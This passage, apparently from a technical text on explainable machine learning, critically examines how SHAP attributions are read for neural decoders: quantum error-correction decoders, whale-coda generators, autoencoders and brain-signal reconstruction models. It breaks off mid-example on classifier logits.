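The decoder works on the Steane code, which encodes one logical qubit in seven data qubits. A data qubit can have a bit flip, which swaps 0 and 1, or a phase flip, which has no counterpart in ordinary bits. When both happen at once, the result is called a Y error. Three parity checks detect bit flips and three more detect phase flips.

The bit-flip checks cover qubits 1-2-3-4, 2-3-5-6 and 3-4-6-7. A flip on qubit 5 fires only the second check, giving the pattern 010, and a flip on qubit 2 gives 110. Each of the seven qubits has its own pattern, so the code can correct any single flip, but two flips can make the correction fail. Flips on qubits 3 and 4 also give 010, because the first and third checks each contain both qubits and the two flips cancel. A decoder that assumes a single error then flips qubit 5, and flips on qubits 3, 4 and 5 together reverse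 the logical qubit without firing any check.

A single fault can cause two flips. To measure a check, the computer makes an extra qubit interact with the check's four data qubits in turn. If the extra qubit has a fault halfway through, the error can spread to the last two data qubits. Physicists call this a hook error. For example, a fault during the measurement of the phase-flip check on qubits 1-2-3-4 can cause bit flips on qubits 3 and 4. To catch such faults, the circuit includes a second extra qubit, the flag, which reads 1 when one occurs.

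| Fault | Flag | Bit-flip checks | Standard correction | Logical qubit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip on qubit 5 | 0 | 010 | Flip qubit 5 | Correct |
| Hook error on qubits 3 and 4 | 1 | 010 | Flip qubit 5 | Flipped |

A fault-tolerant decoder for this code must recover from any single fault, so it has to use the flag, because nothing else distinguishes the two rows. The flag matters in combination with the check, because a flag that fires alone requires no extra correction.

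### The decoder and its explanations

Each round of measurement produces 12 bits, one result and one flag for each of the six checks. Bödeker and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads one round at a time and keeps a memory of earlier rounds, so the same network can handle experiments of different lengths. It takes in the flags and the changes in each check's result since the previous round, and outputs the probability that the logical qubit will be wrong after the standard correction. Separate networks handle bit flips and phase flips.

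In simulations with noise in every gate and measurement, the logical error rate fell roughly with the square of the physical error rate, as expected if a failure requires at least two faults. The networks also made fewer logical errors than a look-up table that applies fixed rules to two rounds at a time.

Two rounds contain 24 bits, so the researchers used DeepSHAP instead of calculating SHAP values exactly. When the network predicted a logical flip, they interpreted the bits with the largest SHAP values as traces of the faults that caused it. They also suggested that low values for two check events at different times show that the network has identified a measurement error.

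The second interpretation is less secure. A misread check changes twice, when the wrong result appears and when the correct result returns, and a good decoder should treat the two changes as cancelling. As in the parity example with rarely firing bits, two bits that cancel can both have tiny SHAP values even when resetting either one would change the output. Low values could therefore come from a network that relies on both changes or from one that ignores them.

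The preprint of *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* compares DeepSHAP with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also passes scores backwards through a network. For a hook error, LRP highlighted the flag and the check that had fired, but also neighbouring checks that had stayed silent. The researchers considered these extra scores noise, but silent checks help to locate an error, since 010 and 110 differ only in the first check. DeepSHAP assigns silent checks low scores partly because its background data, in which checks rarely fire, act much like an all-zero reference. The comparison also involved two different networks, because the researchers applied LRP only to a non-recurrent decoder.

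### How closely DeepSHAP matched exact values

To test the approximation, the researchers trained a smaller, non-recurrent decoder whose 12 input bits were three bit-flip checks and three flags from each of two rounds. With so few bits, they could run every coalition. They computed exact and DeepSHAP values for 14,000 test inputs, using 1,000 training samples to set the reference values. For the exact calculation, they replaced absent bits with their averages.

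They then calculated how strongly the SHAP values of each pair of bits correlated over the test inputs. The exact and approximate methods gave similar patterns, although DeepSHAP seemed to assign extra importance to the pairs that signal hook errors. The researchers concluded that the differences did not affect their interpretation.

This is useful support, but DeepSHAP's error favours the pairs that the analysis was meant to detect. The published comparison also concerns correlations, which can agree even if individual SHAP values do not. For instance, if DeepSHAP doubled every value for one bit, that bit's correlations with the others would stay the same.

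The result may not carry over to the recurrent decoder either, because that decoder uses long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which multiply signals together to control what the memory keeps. The smaller network has no such units, so the test did not cover how DeepSHAP handles them.

### Correlations between SHAP values

For the main decoder, the researchers again calculated the SHAP values of all the bits on many inputs, then correlated the values for each pair of bits to form a correlation matrix. In the bit-flip decoder, the strongest correlations were between the flags and checks that signal a hook error within the same round. Checks of the same type were also correlated. Correlations between bit-flip and phase-flip checks were weaker but statistically significant.

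Bödeker and colleagues thought the first result confirmed that the network had learned to combine flags and checks. They took the last result as evidence that it had learned about Y errors, which can set off both types of check.

A linear decoder shows why these conclusions do not follow from the matrix alone. As with the linear pixel score, the SHAP value of bit i is its weight wᵢ times the difference between its value xᵢ and the reference, which the preprint's supplement takes to be the bit's average E[xᵢ]:

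φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

The average is constant, so it has no effect on correlations. The correlation between two bits' SHAP values is therefore

corr(φᵢ, φⱼ) = wᵢ wⱼ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) / ( |wᵢ| sd(xᵢ) × |wⱼ| sd(xⱼ) ) = ± corr(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation. The sizes of the weights cancel. Only their signs remain, giving a plus if the weights have the same sign and a minus if they have opposite signs. If either weight is exactly zero, that bit's SHAP value never varies and the correlation is undefined.

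Suppose a flag fires in 2% of experiments, a check fires in 5%, and both fire in 1%. The correlation between the two bits is 0.29. With (0, 0) as the reference, four possible decoders give these results:

| Decoder's output | Correlation between SHAP values |
|---|---|
| 0.5 × flag + 0.5 × check | 0.29 |
| 0.9 × flag + 0.001 × check | 0.29 |
| 0.5 × flag − 0.5 × check | −0.29 |
| flag × check | 1 |

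The second decoder hardly uses the check, yet its correlation is the same as the first decoder's. The fourth responds only when both bits fire, so their SHAP values are always equal.

Every pattern in the Steane matrix has a counterpart in the data. A single hook error fires both a flag and a check. Four of the seven data qubits belong to more than one bit-flip check, so a flip on any of them fires several checks together. A Y error fires checks of both types. A linear decoder would reproduce all these correlations, up to sign, even if it gave the phase-flip checks negligible weight. So the matrix does not show that the network makes meaningful use of Y errors.

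The real decoder is not linear, so its matrix may contain more than this. A correlation in the matrix well above the correlation between the bits themselves would suggest that the network responds to those bits in combination. The paper does not show the correlations between the bits, so readers cannot tell how large any excess is.

Even an excess would need careful interpretation, because the network's last step can change the correlation between two bits' contributions even if the network gives the pair no special treatment. This step converts a score into a probability using an S-shaped function. For each input, DeepSHAP scales every bit's contribution at this step by the same factor, but the factor varies between inputs. Comparing hook pairs with other pairs of flags and checks helps, since the same step affects them all, but the correlations between contributions in these other pairs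 also need to be compared with the pairs' correlations in the data.

The decoder's performance is better evidence that it uses flags. Bödeker and colleagues placed every possible single fault in a simulated two-round experiment, and the trained network corrected them all. A network that ignored flags would have failed this test, because a hook error and an ordinary flip can produce the same check results.

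### Following a decoder through training

The researchers also saved a bit-flip decoder after each of 50 training epochs (passes through its 100,000 training examples). They ran the single-fault test on each saved version and calculated its SHAP correlations on a separate dataset.

About 4% of uncorrected single faults cause a logical error. For roughly the first 20 epochs, the network almost always recommended no correction, so its failure rate stayed near this level. The first signs of successful decoding appeared around epoch 16. By epoch 27, the network corrected all single faults, and by about epoch 30, its logical error rate scaled with the square of the physical error rate.

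At around the same time, the SHAP correlations began to rise, both for the hook pairs and for other pairs of flags and checks. The correlations for the hook pairs then rose above the others and levelled off slightly above 0.25, while the others flattened and declined. The researchers suggest that the network initially treated any flag combined with any check as a warning, then learned which combinations mattered.

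These changes are stronger evidence than a single matrix. With fixed data, the correlations between the bits stay the same, so any change in the SHAP correlations must come from the network. In a linear decoder, the SHAP correlations could change only if a weight changed sign or became zero.

Sign changes could still explain part of the rise, because the published curves average over several pairs. Suppose three hook pairs each have a correlation of 0.3 in the data. If a linear decoder's weights give one pair the wrong sign, the average SHAP correlation is (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3)/3 = 0.1. Correcting that sign raises the average to 0.3, even if the network hasn't learned to respond to the combination of bits in any pair. Plotting each pair separately would show whether this happened. The proposed sequence, from general warning to specific rule, is plausible but is based on one training run.

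Bödeker and colleagues propose SHAP correlations as an alternative sign of fault tolerance in real experiments, where researchers cannot place every fault deliberately. But these correlations cannot certify that a decoder is fault-tolerant. If one decoder outputs p and another outputs 1 − p, their SHAP values differ only in sign, so their correlation matrices are identical, even though the second decoder is wrong whenever the first is right.

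A threshold of 0.25 would not transfer reliably to other devices either, because the correlations between flags and checks depend on the noise. The method could still help monitor training on a fixed dataset, alongside measurements of the error rate, but it would miss some improvements. In this run, the logical error rate kept falling after the hook correlations levelled off, as the network learned to correct more combinations of two faults.

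### The decoder with two outputs

Bödeker and colleagues then trained one network to predict bit flips and phase flips together. For a fixed network size, this roughly halves the computation needed to decode both. They also hoped that sharing information would help the network correct Y errors.

The combined decoder was still fault-tolerant, but it performed worse than the separate networks. Its pseudo-threshold was about half of theirs. This is the physical error rate at which the logical qubit becomes as error-prone as a physical one, so encoding is no longer worthwhile.

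SHAP correlations seemed to explain why. A hook error that causes phase flips typically raises a flag in one round and fires a phase-flip check in the next. The SHAP values of these flag-check pairs were strongly correlated for the phase-flip output, as expected, but also for the bit-flip output, even though the pairs carry no special information about bit flips. The researchers concluded that the network was wrongly applying its phase-flip rules to bit flips, and conjectured that the two calculations interfered with each other.

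The linear example gives another possible explanation. Suppose the phase-flip output has weights of 0.5 on the flag and the check, while the bit-flip output has weights of 0.001. The two outputs have identical SHAP correlations for this pair, even though the bit-flip output barely depends on either bit. Judging whether the pair matters requires the size of its SHAP values, which the correlation matrix leaves out.

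Comparing two decoders on the same data would remove this ambiguity. If the combined decoder's bit-flip output had strong correlations between these bits and the separate bit-flip decoder did not, the difference would have to come from the networks, though it could still be a difference in signs or in very small weights. The paper shows the two outputs of the combined network, but not the separate bit-flip decoder's correlations across consecutive rounds.

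The researchers did not intervene on the suspect bits or the network's hidden units to confirm their diagnosis. They note that DeepSHAP can also assign values to hidden units, but leave this for later work. They could have scrambled the phase-flip information in the test data and measured whether bit-flip decoding improved. They could also have changed one flag and the following check together to see directly whether the bit-flip output responded to the pair.

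The poor performance fits the idea of interference, but simpler causes are also possible. Each simulated experiment reveals either the bit-flip answer or the phase-flip answer, so each training example trains only one output. The combined network also has to learn two tasks with about the same capacity as a network that learns one. According to the preprint, the researchers did not extensively optimise the training settings, so better training might close some of the gap.

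### SHAP and causal estimates for sperm-whale clicks

Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) did intervene on code bits in *Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference*. They studied a network that turns five code bits and 95 random numbers into audio of sperm-whale codas, which are short series of clicks. The network was trained on 2,209 real codas alongside a second network that had to recover the code from the generated sound. This encouraged the generator to give each code a recognisable effect.

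The researchers varied one code bit at a time while keeping the other four at zero. They ran every setting with the same 2,500 sets of random numbers and used an algorithm to count the clicks in each recording. Because they controlled all the inputs, the differences in the counts measured the bit's causal effect on the generator's output.

Bit 1 had the clearest effect on the number of clicks. On average across the full range of settings, raising it by one unit added about 0.10 clicks, while the other bits' effects ranged from −0.05 to −0.01. Bit 0 mainly changed the average frequency of the sound, and bit 3 changed how much the frequency varied between clicks. In a separately trained generator with six code bits, bit 0 controlled the number of clicks, so the numbering of the bits has no meaning.

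These effects became distinct only when the researchers set bits to extreme values, as high as 12.5, when the training range went up to 1. Within that range, several bits affected the number of clicks. The estimates describe how the generator responds to extreme bit values, and may exaggerate how separate the bits' effects are on ordinary codes.

Beguš and colleagues used SHAP only as a cross-check and did not apply it to the generator. They trained boosted decision trees to predict the number of clicks from the generator's inputs, then computed SHAP values for the trees. Bit 1 received the most credit, and higher settings raised the predicted number, in agreement with the causal estimates.

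The agreement is reassuring but limited, because the trees were trained on the same generated recordings that the researchers had used for the causal estimates, so the two results are not independent. In the data for bit 1, the other four bits were always zero and could not receive any SHAP credit, so the ranking compared bit 1 only with the random inputs. It supports the conclusion that bit 1, rather than an accident of the random inputs, drove the change in clicks.

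The experiment also avoided the main difficulty with the Steane data. The researchers set the code bit independently of the random numbers, so correlations between inputs could not produce a misleading pattern. An engineer could do the same with a quantum decoder by feeding it artificial syndromes, although the hardware would rarely or never produce some of them.

### Attention in a larger quantum decoder

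The Steane decoder is small by current standards. *Machine Learning Approaches to Decoding Topological Quantum Codes* (Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from early demonstrations towards larger codes, data from real processors and decoding during computation. It gives the number of input bits for a surface code as (r + 1)(d² − 1), where r is the number of measurement rounds and d is the code distance, a measure of its size. With d = 11 and 11 rounds, that is 1,440 bits. The Steane researchers checked a fast SHAP method by running every coalition of 12 bits, which would be impossible with 1,440.

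Many newer decoders use attention, in which a network calculates weights that control how much one part of its input contributes to the representation of another. Researchers can plot these weights directly, and *Neural Decoders for Universal Quantum Algorithms* (Bonilla Ataides, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes such plots for a decoder that follows several logical qubits through a computation.

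At the start of the circuit, each logical qubit's attention was mainly on itself. After each layer of gates that linked pairs of qubits, the attention weights between the linked qubits increased. Errors can spread through those gates, so the researchers concluded that the network had learned to follow physically meaningful routes. They acknowledged that the plots capture only coarse correlations and that explaining the network's reasoning in more depth remains an open problem.

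Attention weights come from inside the network, so they are closer to its mechanism than a SHAP value for an input bit. But they describe only one step of the computation, and a large weight has little effect on the answer if later layers discard the information it carries.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the attention plot partly reproduces the circuit diagram the network was given. The decoder receives a list of the gates and the logical qubits they connect, and part of the network passes information along those connections before attention acts on it. One could test this by keeping the gates the same but changing how errors spread, then retraining the decoder and checking whether the attention weights change.

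Bonilla Ataides and colleagues provide more direct evidence about neighbouring qubits in another experiment. On a circuit in which errors spread only locally, a decoder that could combine information from neighbouring logical qubits performed substantially better than one that could not. This shows that the neighbours' data contain useful information that a trained decoder can use, but it does not validate the attention plot for the first network.

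### Decoders for classical codes

For the classical codes that protect ordinary digital messages, *Interplay Between Belief Propagation and Transformer* (2025) argues for attention-based decoders on the grounds that they can capture dependencies between distant code bits. This is a reason to choose the design, but it doesn't show which dependencies a trained decoder uses.

*5G LDPC Linear Transformer for Channel Decoding* (2025) reports that an attention-based decoder for an error-correcting code used in mobile phones quickly learned to perform about as well as one iteration of belief propagation. Belief propagation is a standard algorithm in which bits and parity checks exchange estimates of which bits are wrong. Similar performance does not show that the network does the same calculation.

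SHAP could help to test that idea. In one iteration of belief propagation, the estimate for a bit depends only on the received values of that bit and the bits that share a check with it. Under the interventional rule, the exact SHAP values of all other bits would be zero. A non-zero value for any of them would show that the network computes something else. Zeros for all of them would be consistent with belief propagation but would not establish it, since a different calculation could depend on the same bits.

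## What does a SHAP map mean when the output is a reconstruction?

When a decoder outputs an image, each output pixel has its own SHAP values. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes this for outputs with several elements in general. Together, the values form a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output pixel.

Drawing a single map with one number per input requires reducing this matrix, and each way of reducing it gives the map a different meaning.

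### From a matrix to one map

Keeping a single column suits a narrow question, such as why the decoder drew a stroke in a particular place, but leaves out the rest of the image.

Adding up each row gives one number per input for the whole image. By linearity, this sum is the input's SHAP value for the image's total brightness. A bit that shifts a stroke to the left, darkening ten pixels and brightening ten others by the same amount, therefore gets zero.

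Adding up absolute values avoids this cancellation. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) used this sum in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* to plot attributions for a network that forecasts the three variables of a chaotic system. They point out that the sum discards the sign of each influence, which was the sharpest difference between the families of attribution methods they compared. They also calculated reference attributions from the system's equations. The network's attributions could differ most from these where its forecasts were best, so an accurate output does not guarantee that the attributions match the physics.

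Summing absolute values also accumulates estimation errors. Suppose KernelSHAP's estimates for a 784-pixel image have a standard error of 0.01. An input that the decoder ignores should get zero, but its 784 absolute values would add up to about 6, the same total as for a bit that brightens 20 pixels by 0.3 each.

The other approach is to reduce the output to one number before calculating SHAP values. If that number is the squared error, an input gets a negative value when it brings the image closer to the target and a positive value when it takes the image further away. Calculating the error requires a known target, so this works on test data but usually not on new codes.

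The payoff can also be a similarity score, which again requires a reference to compare the output with. The attributions then depend on which differences don't affect the score. For instance, the correlation between two images doesn't change if every pixel of one gets brighter by the same amount. A bit that only shifts brightness in this way gets zero attribution under correlation, even if it removes most of the squared error.

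### Two pixels and two bits

A small decoder shows how much the choice of payoff matters. Pixel A is 0.5 below its target at the reference. Bit 1 raises it by 0.3 and bit 2 raises it by 0.2, so with both bits present it reaches the target. Pixel B starts on target, and bit 1 raises it by 0.3, which makes it too bright. The effects simply add up, so the SHAP values for each pixel's brightness are the amounts just given. The squared errors are:

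| Bits present | Error at A | Error at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| bit 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| bit 2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| both | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Bit 1 changes the total error by −0.12 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −0.06. Bit 2 changes the error by −0.16 or −0.04, so its SHAP value is −0.10. The ways of reducing the matrix give these results:

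| Quantity | Bit 1 | Bit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of pixel A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Brightness of pixel B | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sum over both pixels | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Squared error | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Bit 1 changes the image three times as much as bit 2, but bit 2 reduces the error more. An engineer who could keep only one bit and chose the one that changes the image more would keep bit 1 and have an error of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for bit 2.

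When effects add up like this, a bit's error credit at a pixel is minus its brightness credit there, multiplied by the sum of the pixel's shortfalls at the reference and in the final image. At pixel A these shortfalls are 0.5 and 0, so bit 1 gets −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15. At pixel B they are 0 and −0.3, so bit 1 gets −0.3 × −0.3 = +0.09. The two error credits sum to −0.06.

If a pixel starts 0.5 too dark and ends 0.5 too bright, the two errors cancel, and every bit gets zero error credit at that pixel. The bits have changed its brightness by a full unit, but the size of the error is the same as before. A blank area on an error map can therefore hide large effects on the image.

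### Autoencoders that copy their input

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, usually after compressing it into a smaller code. If it does this perfectly, each output pixel equals the matching input pixel. Each input pixel then affects only its own copy, and its SHAP value there is its brightness minus the reference brightness. Its SHAP values for all other output pixels are zero.

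If the reference is black, adding up the absolute SHAP values gives back the input image exactly. With squared error as the payoff and the original image as the target, each pixel gets minus the square of its difference from the reference, which also produces a picture of the input. For a handwritten 3, both maps show a 3. A wire connecting each input to its output would produce the same maps, so they don't show that the network has learned to attend to pen strokes.

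The matrix's off-diagonal entries are more informative because they show where the network uses one pixel to reconstruct another. A network that has learned how strokes continue might use the pixels on either side of a gap to fill it in. Removing each pixel's effect on its own reconstruction before summing the rows would make such influences easier to see.

The result also depends on whether the target stays fixed as SHAP replaces pixels. Comparing each reconstruction with the original image shows which pixels helped to reconstruct that image. If the comparison is instead with the altered image that the network received, the map shows which pixels make an input hard to reconstruct. A network that copies its input perfectly then has no error, whichever pixels are replaced, so its map is blank.

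### Explaining anomalies

The second question arises when people use autoencoders to find unusual records. The network learns to reconstruct ordinary records, so one it reconstructs badly is probably abnormal. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, developed an early method for explaining such cases. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (2025) lists related work that applied Shapley values to the reconstruction errors of principal component analysis (PCA), a linear compression method, on data including radar returns and mammograms.

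Antwarg and colleagues' method keeps several columns of the matrix separate. It selects the features with the largest errors until they cover a chosen share of the total error, then runs KernelSHAP on the reconstructed value of each one. It leaves out each feature's effect on its own reconstruction, so the explanation includes only the other features.

In one example, a 30-year-old receives a large prescription of painkillers. The true amount, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1, but the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. The patient's age, lack of illness and recent previous prescription push the reconstruction down, away from the true amount, so the SHAP-based method lists them as contributing to the anomaly. A recent car accident pushes the reconstruction up, so the method lists it as offsetting the anomaly.

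These labels depend only on whether the final reconstruction is above or below the true value. Suppose the true value is 1, the reference reconstruction is 1.5 and the final one is 0.9. A feature responsible for the whole drop would count as contributing to the anomaly, although it reduced the error from 0.5 to 0.1. This should be uncommon for the large errors that the method selects, but it shows that a feature's contribution to a reconstructed value can differ from its contribution to the error.

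The researchers also tried using the total error as the payoff. In most cases, the features with the largest SHAP values were those with the largest errors. They took this as support for SHAP, but it also suggests that the total-error map added little to the list of errors the autoencoder already provides. They preferred their column-by-column method because it connects each badly reconstructed feature to the others.

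To test that method, they built autoencoders by hand for artificial records in which X₅ = X₁ + X₂ and X₆ = X₃ + X₄. They created 5,000 anomalies by replacing X₅ or X₆ with a random number. The method found the expected features in all but seven cases, and in every case once they enlarged the background data.

The test shows that the method can recover known connections, but not that SHAP can identify the faulty value. One autoencoder reconstructs X₅ by adding X₁ and X₂. If X₅ is wrong, its reconstruction error is large, but SHAP attributes the reconstruction to X₁ and X₂, which are both correct. Another autoencoder reconstructs X₁ as X₅ − X₂, so the same fault produces a large error at X₁, even though X₁ is correct. The researchers counted an explanation as right if it contained all three related features, even if it didn't single out the altered one.

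They also tested the explanations on real data by replacing the highlighted features with their average values. For 400 anomalous credit-card transactions, this lowered the mean error from 0.0252 to 0.0173 with features chosen using SHAP, to 0.0181 with features chosen at random, and to 0.0189 with features chosen using LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction. Random choices therefore achieved most of the reduction that SHAP did. On records of network attacks, replacing SHAP's features with averages raised the error slightly, from 0.0005 to 0.0006, while replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered it to 0.0003.

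The method was also tested at a car manufacturer, where experts used its explanations to review 114 unusual warranty claims. Four of the experts said in interviews that the explanations helped them decide what to examine first. In more than 85% of the claims, the first one to three features explained why the claim was unusual. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from SHAP, and an explanation that makes sense to an expert may still misdescribe the autoencoder.

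### Ranking the parts of a compressed code

The two-bit example resembles the practical problem of choosing the size of a compressed code. In *Efficient structuring of the latent space for controllable data reconstruction and compression*, Trunz, Weinmann and colleagues (2022) used Shapley values to decide which latent variables, the numbers that make up the code, a decoder could do without. They trained a network with more variables than it needed, ranked them halfway through training, removed the lowest-ranked ones and continued training.

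The method measures each variable's effect on the decoder's output, not on its error. It sets variables absent from a coalition to zero. For each coalition size, it calculates a variable's average effect on each output value, then sums the absolute values of these averages over the outputs. Finally, it averages these sums over coalition sizes and many example codes.

Taking absolute values before averaging over coalition sizes changes the meaning of the scores. Suppose a code has two variables, and one of them brightens a pixel by 0.2 if added first but darkens it by 0.2 if added second. Its Shapley value is zero, but its score under this method is 0.2. A nonzero score makes sense for pruning, since the variable does affect the image. But the scores no longer add up to the change in the output, so they are not strictly Shapley values.

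One of their applications was a decoder that predicts how a material looks from different angles and under different lighting. They started with 32 latent variables for each material. Leather needed eight of them to cover about 98% of the total score, a fabric needed 12 and a carpet 17. After looking at the images and errors, they kept five, seven and nine variables, respectively. The pruned networks finished with nearly the same error as networks trained from the start with the same number of variables.

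They also tested an image-compression network with 32 channels, and continued training after pruning it to different sizes:

| Channels kept | Share of total score | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 98% | 3% |
| 25 | 95% | 7% |
| 22 | 92% | 10% |
| 7 | 58% | 75% |

In the table, keeping seven channels preserved more than half the output credit but raised the reconstruction error by three-quarters, so a share of credit cannot be read as a share of reconstruction quality.

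Adding variables in order of their scores reduced the error much faster than adding them in random order, so the scores give some information about which variables matter to the trained decoder. But this comparison was made before any further training, which might let a decoder recover from a poor choice of variables. Repeating the same training with randomly chosen variables would have shown how much the ranking contributed to the final result.

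Trunz and colleagues support their approach with a proof that, for a linear model with reconstruction error as the payoff, ranking components by Shapley values gives the best order for compression. They argue that the proof still applies to their output-based scores if absolute values replace the signed differences. This doesn't hold for every code, even with a linear decoder, because the proof covers components whose effects on the output don't overlap. In the two-bit decoder, both bits affect pixel A, and bit 1 also makes pixel B less accurate.

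### SHAP values for a model of the error

In *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) used a less direct method to produce a brain map from reconstruction error. They trained autoencoders on scans of grey-matter distribution in people with normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease. They then calculated each scan's total reconstruction error and its average intensity in each region of a standard brain atlas.

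For each diagnostic group, the researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the error from the regional averages. They then used SHAP to explain the forest's predictions and coloured each brain region by its average importance. The resulting map explains the forest, although it looks like an explanation of the autoencoder.

The difference matters because the forest can use any pattern that predicts the error. Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs one shrunken region poorly, and a second region usually shrinks at the same time. The forest may rely on the second region, which then appears bright on the map even if the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. To explain the autoencoder itself, one would have to replace regions in the scan, run the autoencoder on each altered scan and measure the change in error.

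The researchers also rescaled each map so that the least important region was 0 and the most important was almost exactly 1. The same colour in two maps can therefore represent different SHAP values, as it can in the SHAP library's heat maps.

The top regions in the normal group, compared with Alzheimer's patients, included the right supplementary motor area and the right lingual gyrus, part of the visual cortex. The researchers describe such regions as potential biomarkers, but they are more cautious in their discussion, where they warn that unvalidated tools risk becoming "science as seen through a colormap". Agreement with the medical literature makes the regions more plausible as signs of disease, but it's weak evidence about how the autoencoder reconstructs scans.

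### Brain regions and captions

A similarity score can be used to explain an output that has no pixels, such as a caption. Feng and Nie (2025), in *Brain2Text Decoding Model Reveals the Neural Mechanisms of Visual Semantic Processing*, decoded four volunteers' functional MRI scans into captions for the photographs they were viewing. One network turned each scan into 1,536 numbers representing a sentence, and a second, already trained on text, turned those numbers into words.

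They grouped the scan's voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, into nine brain regions, which form only 512 coalitions. For each coalition, they replaced the absent regions with their average activity and generated a new caption. They then used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to score how well the caption matched the photograph itself rather than a human caption.

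The MT+ complex (which responds to motion and objects), the ventral visual stream and the inferior parietal region received the most credit. Size may explain part of this, because replacing a larger region removes more data. By the paper's counts, the MT+ complex has about 2,400 voxels and the superior parietal region has 139. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the secondary visual region is as large as the MT+ complex and was not among the main contributors.

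A region's SHAP credit in one decoder is also a poor guide to whether the next decoder should include it. In a decoder trained on the whole visual cortex, the lower-level visual regions received positive credit, yet a decoder trained without them had a higher CLIP score (69.1 compared with 67.9). Both can be true because SHAP removes a region from a network that was trained with it, while retraining lets the network adapt to the region's absence. The lower-level regions might, for instance, have caused the first decoder to overfit.

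Feng and Nie repeated the analysis on a second dataset and found a broadly similar pattern. The decoder was much less accurate there, with scores of 45 to 49 for the three volunteers listed, so the agreement only modestly supports the original ranking. They also interpret the SHAP values as evidence about how the brain processes meaning, but the values more directly show which regions this decoder needed to produce captions with high CLIP scores. A region might carry meaning that the decoder failed to extract or that doesn't raise the CLIP score.

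When all nine regions are replaced by their averages, the decoder still writes a caption, and that caption's score is the base value. The SHAP values divide only the difference between the base value and the score for the full scan, so none of the nine bars includes what the decoder can achieve without information about the particular photograph.

### What the decoder already knows

A decoder learns from its training data what typical outputs look like, and researchers call this knowledge its prior. A decoder with a strong prior can produce a detailed picture from very little information.

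The extreme case is a decoder with a one-bit code and two stored photographs. It outputs a plane if the bit is 0 and a cat if the bit is 1. With 0 as the reference, the bit's SHAP value at each output pixel is the difference between the two photographs at that pixel. A heat map of these values shows whiskers and fur in fine detail, all attributed to one bit. The bit determined which photograph appeared, but the details came from the decoder's weights, which get no credit because SHAP divides it only among the inputs.

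The prior therefore affects a SHAP map in two ways. Anything the decoder produces regardless of the input is part of the base image and gets no credit. When the decoder adds details in response to an input, SHAP credits them to that input, even if the input conveyed only a general category.

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much information some brain decoders need. One of them, BrainDiffuser, reconstructs photographs from about 14,000 voxels. The researchers added a bottleneck that compressed each scan into a short list of numbers, the only input to the rest of the decoder, and retrained the system for each list length. With 50 numbers, BrainDiffuser kept 75% to 100% of its original performance, depending on the measure of image quality.

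They also fed the system random noise in place of brain data, and separately gave its image generator the correct internal representation of each photograph. On a CLIP-based measure of similarity, reconstructions from noise scored about 0.48 and those from the correct representation about 0.88. A reconstruction could therefore score about 0.48 without any information from the brain, and perfect decoding would add only about 0.40.

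The bottleneck result shows that a small amount of information is enough to produce images of similar measured quality. The decoder may still have used far more than 50 voxels, because each of the 50 numbers can combine thousands of them. A SHAP map over the scan could therefore be bright across a large area even though very little information passed through. The result doesn't show how much information the original decoder used, because the researchers retrained the system with each bottleneck.

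In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested the prior's role by changing the test images. They studied BrainDiffuser and a similar method, which had both produced convincing results on a dataset with similar training and test images. On a second dataset, designed so that training and test images would not share categories, the reconstructions still looked realistic but often didn't match what the volunteers had seen. When the volunteers viewed simple geometric shapes, the decoders produced realistic pictures that looked quite different from the shapes. An older, simpler method gave faithful results on both datasets, so the second set of brain recordings contained usable information.

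The researchers also shuffled each voxel's values across the test scans, which destroyed the connection between a scan and its photograph. One decoder could still produce convincing results if they generated five images and kept the one most similar to the true photograph, as its original study had done. The information about the photograph came from this selection step. A SHAP map of the selected image would still divide its pixel values among the voxels, because the generator responds to its input even when that input is meaningless.

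Later work describes the same problem more generally. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that looking realistic doesn't show that a reconstruction is genuine, because the generator makes spurious ones look real too. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), the less a decoder depends on the brain signal, the closer its output gets to the prior's typical image for the category it has inferred. The review recommends running the decoder with no real signal to estimate how much it depends on the signal.

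Many image generators also take random noise as an input, including the one Shao and colleagues used to turn 16 bits into digits. If the noise changes between coalitions, SHAP can attribute the noise's effects to a bit. Keeping the noise fixed prevents this, but the map then explains only one of the images that the code could produce. With different noise, the same bit might change a stroke's slant instead of its thickness, so its map over the output pixels would differ even though the code and decoder were the same.

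## What does a SHAP map mean when the output is a class?

A classifier produces several numbers for each class, and a SHAP map explains only one of them. The network first gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities p that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The payoff can be a class's logit, its probability, or the difference between two classes' logits. That difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, which is the log-odds when there are only two classes. A pixel can get a large share of the credit for one of these payoffs and none for another.

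### Logits, probabilities and differences

Suppose a decoder has to tell a handwritten 4 from a 9, and both logits are 0 at the reference. Pixel A lies in the vertical stroke that the two digits share, and it raises both logits by 2. Pixel B lies in the gap at the top of the 4, and it raises only the logit for 4, by 1. The SHAP values are:

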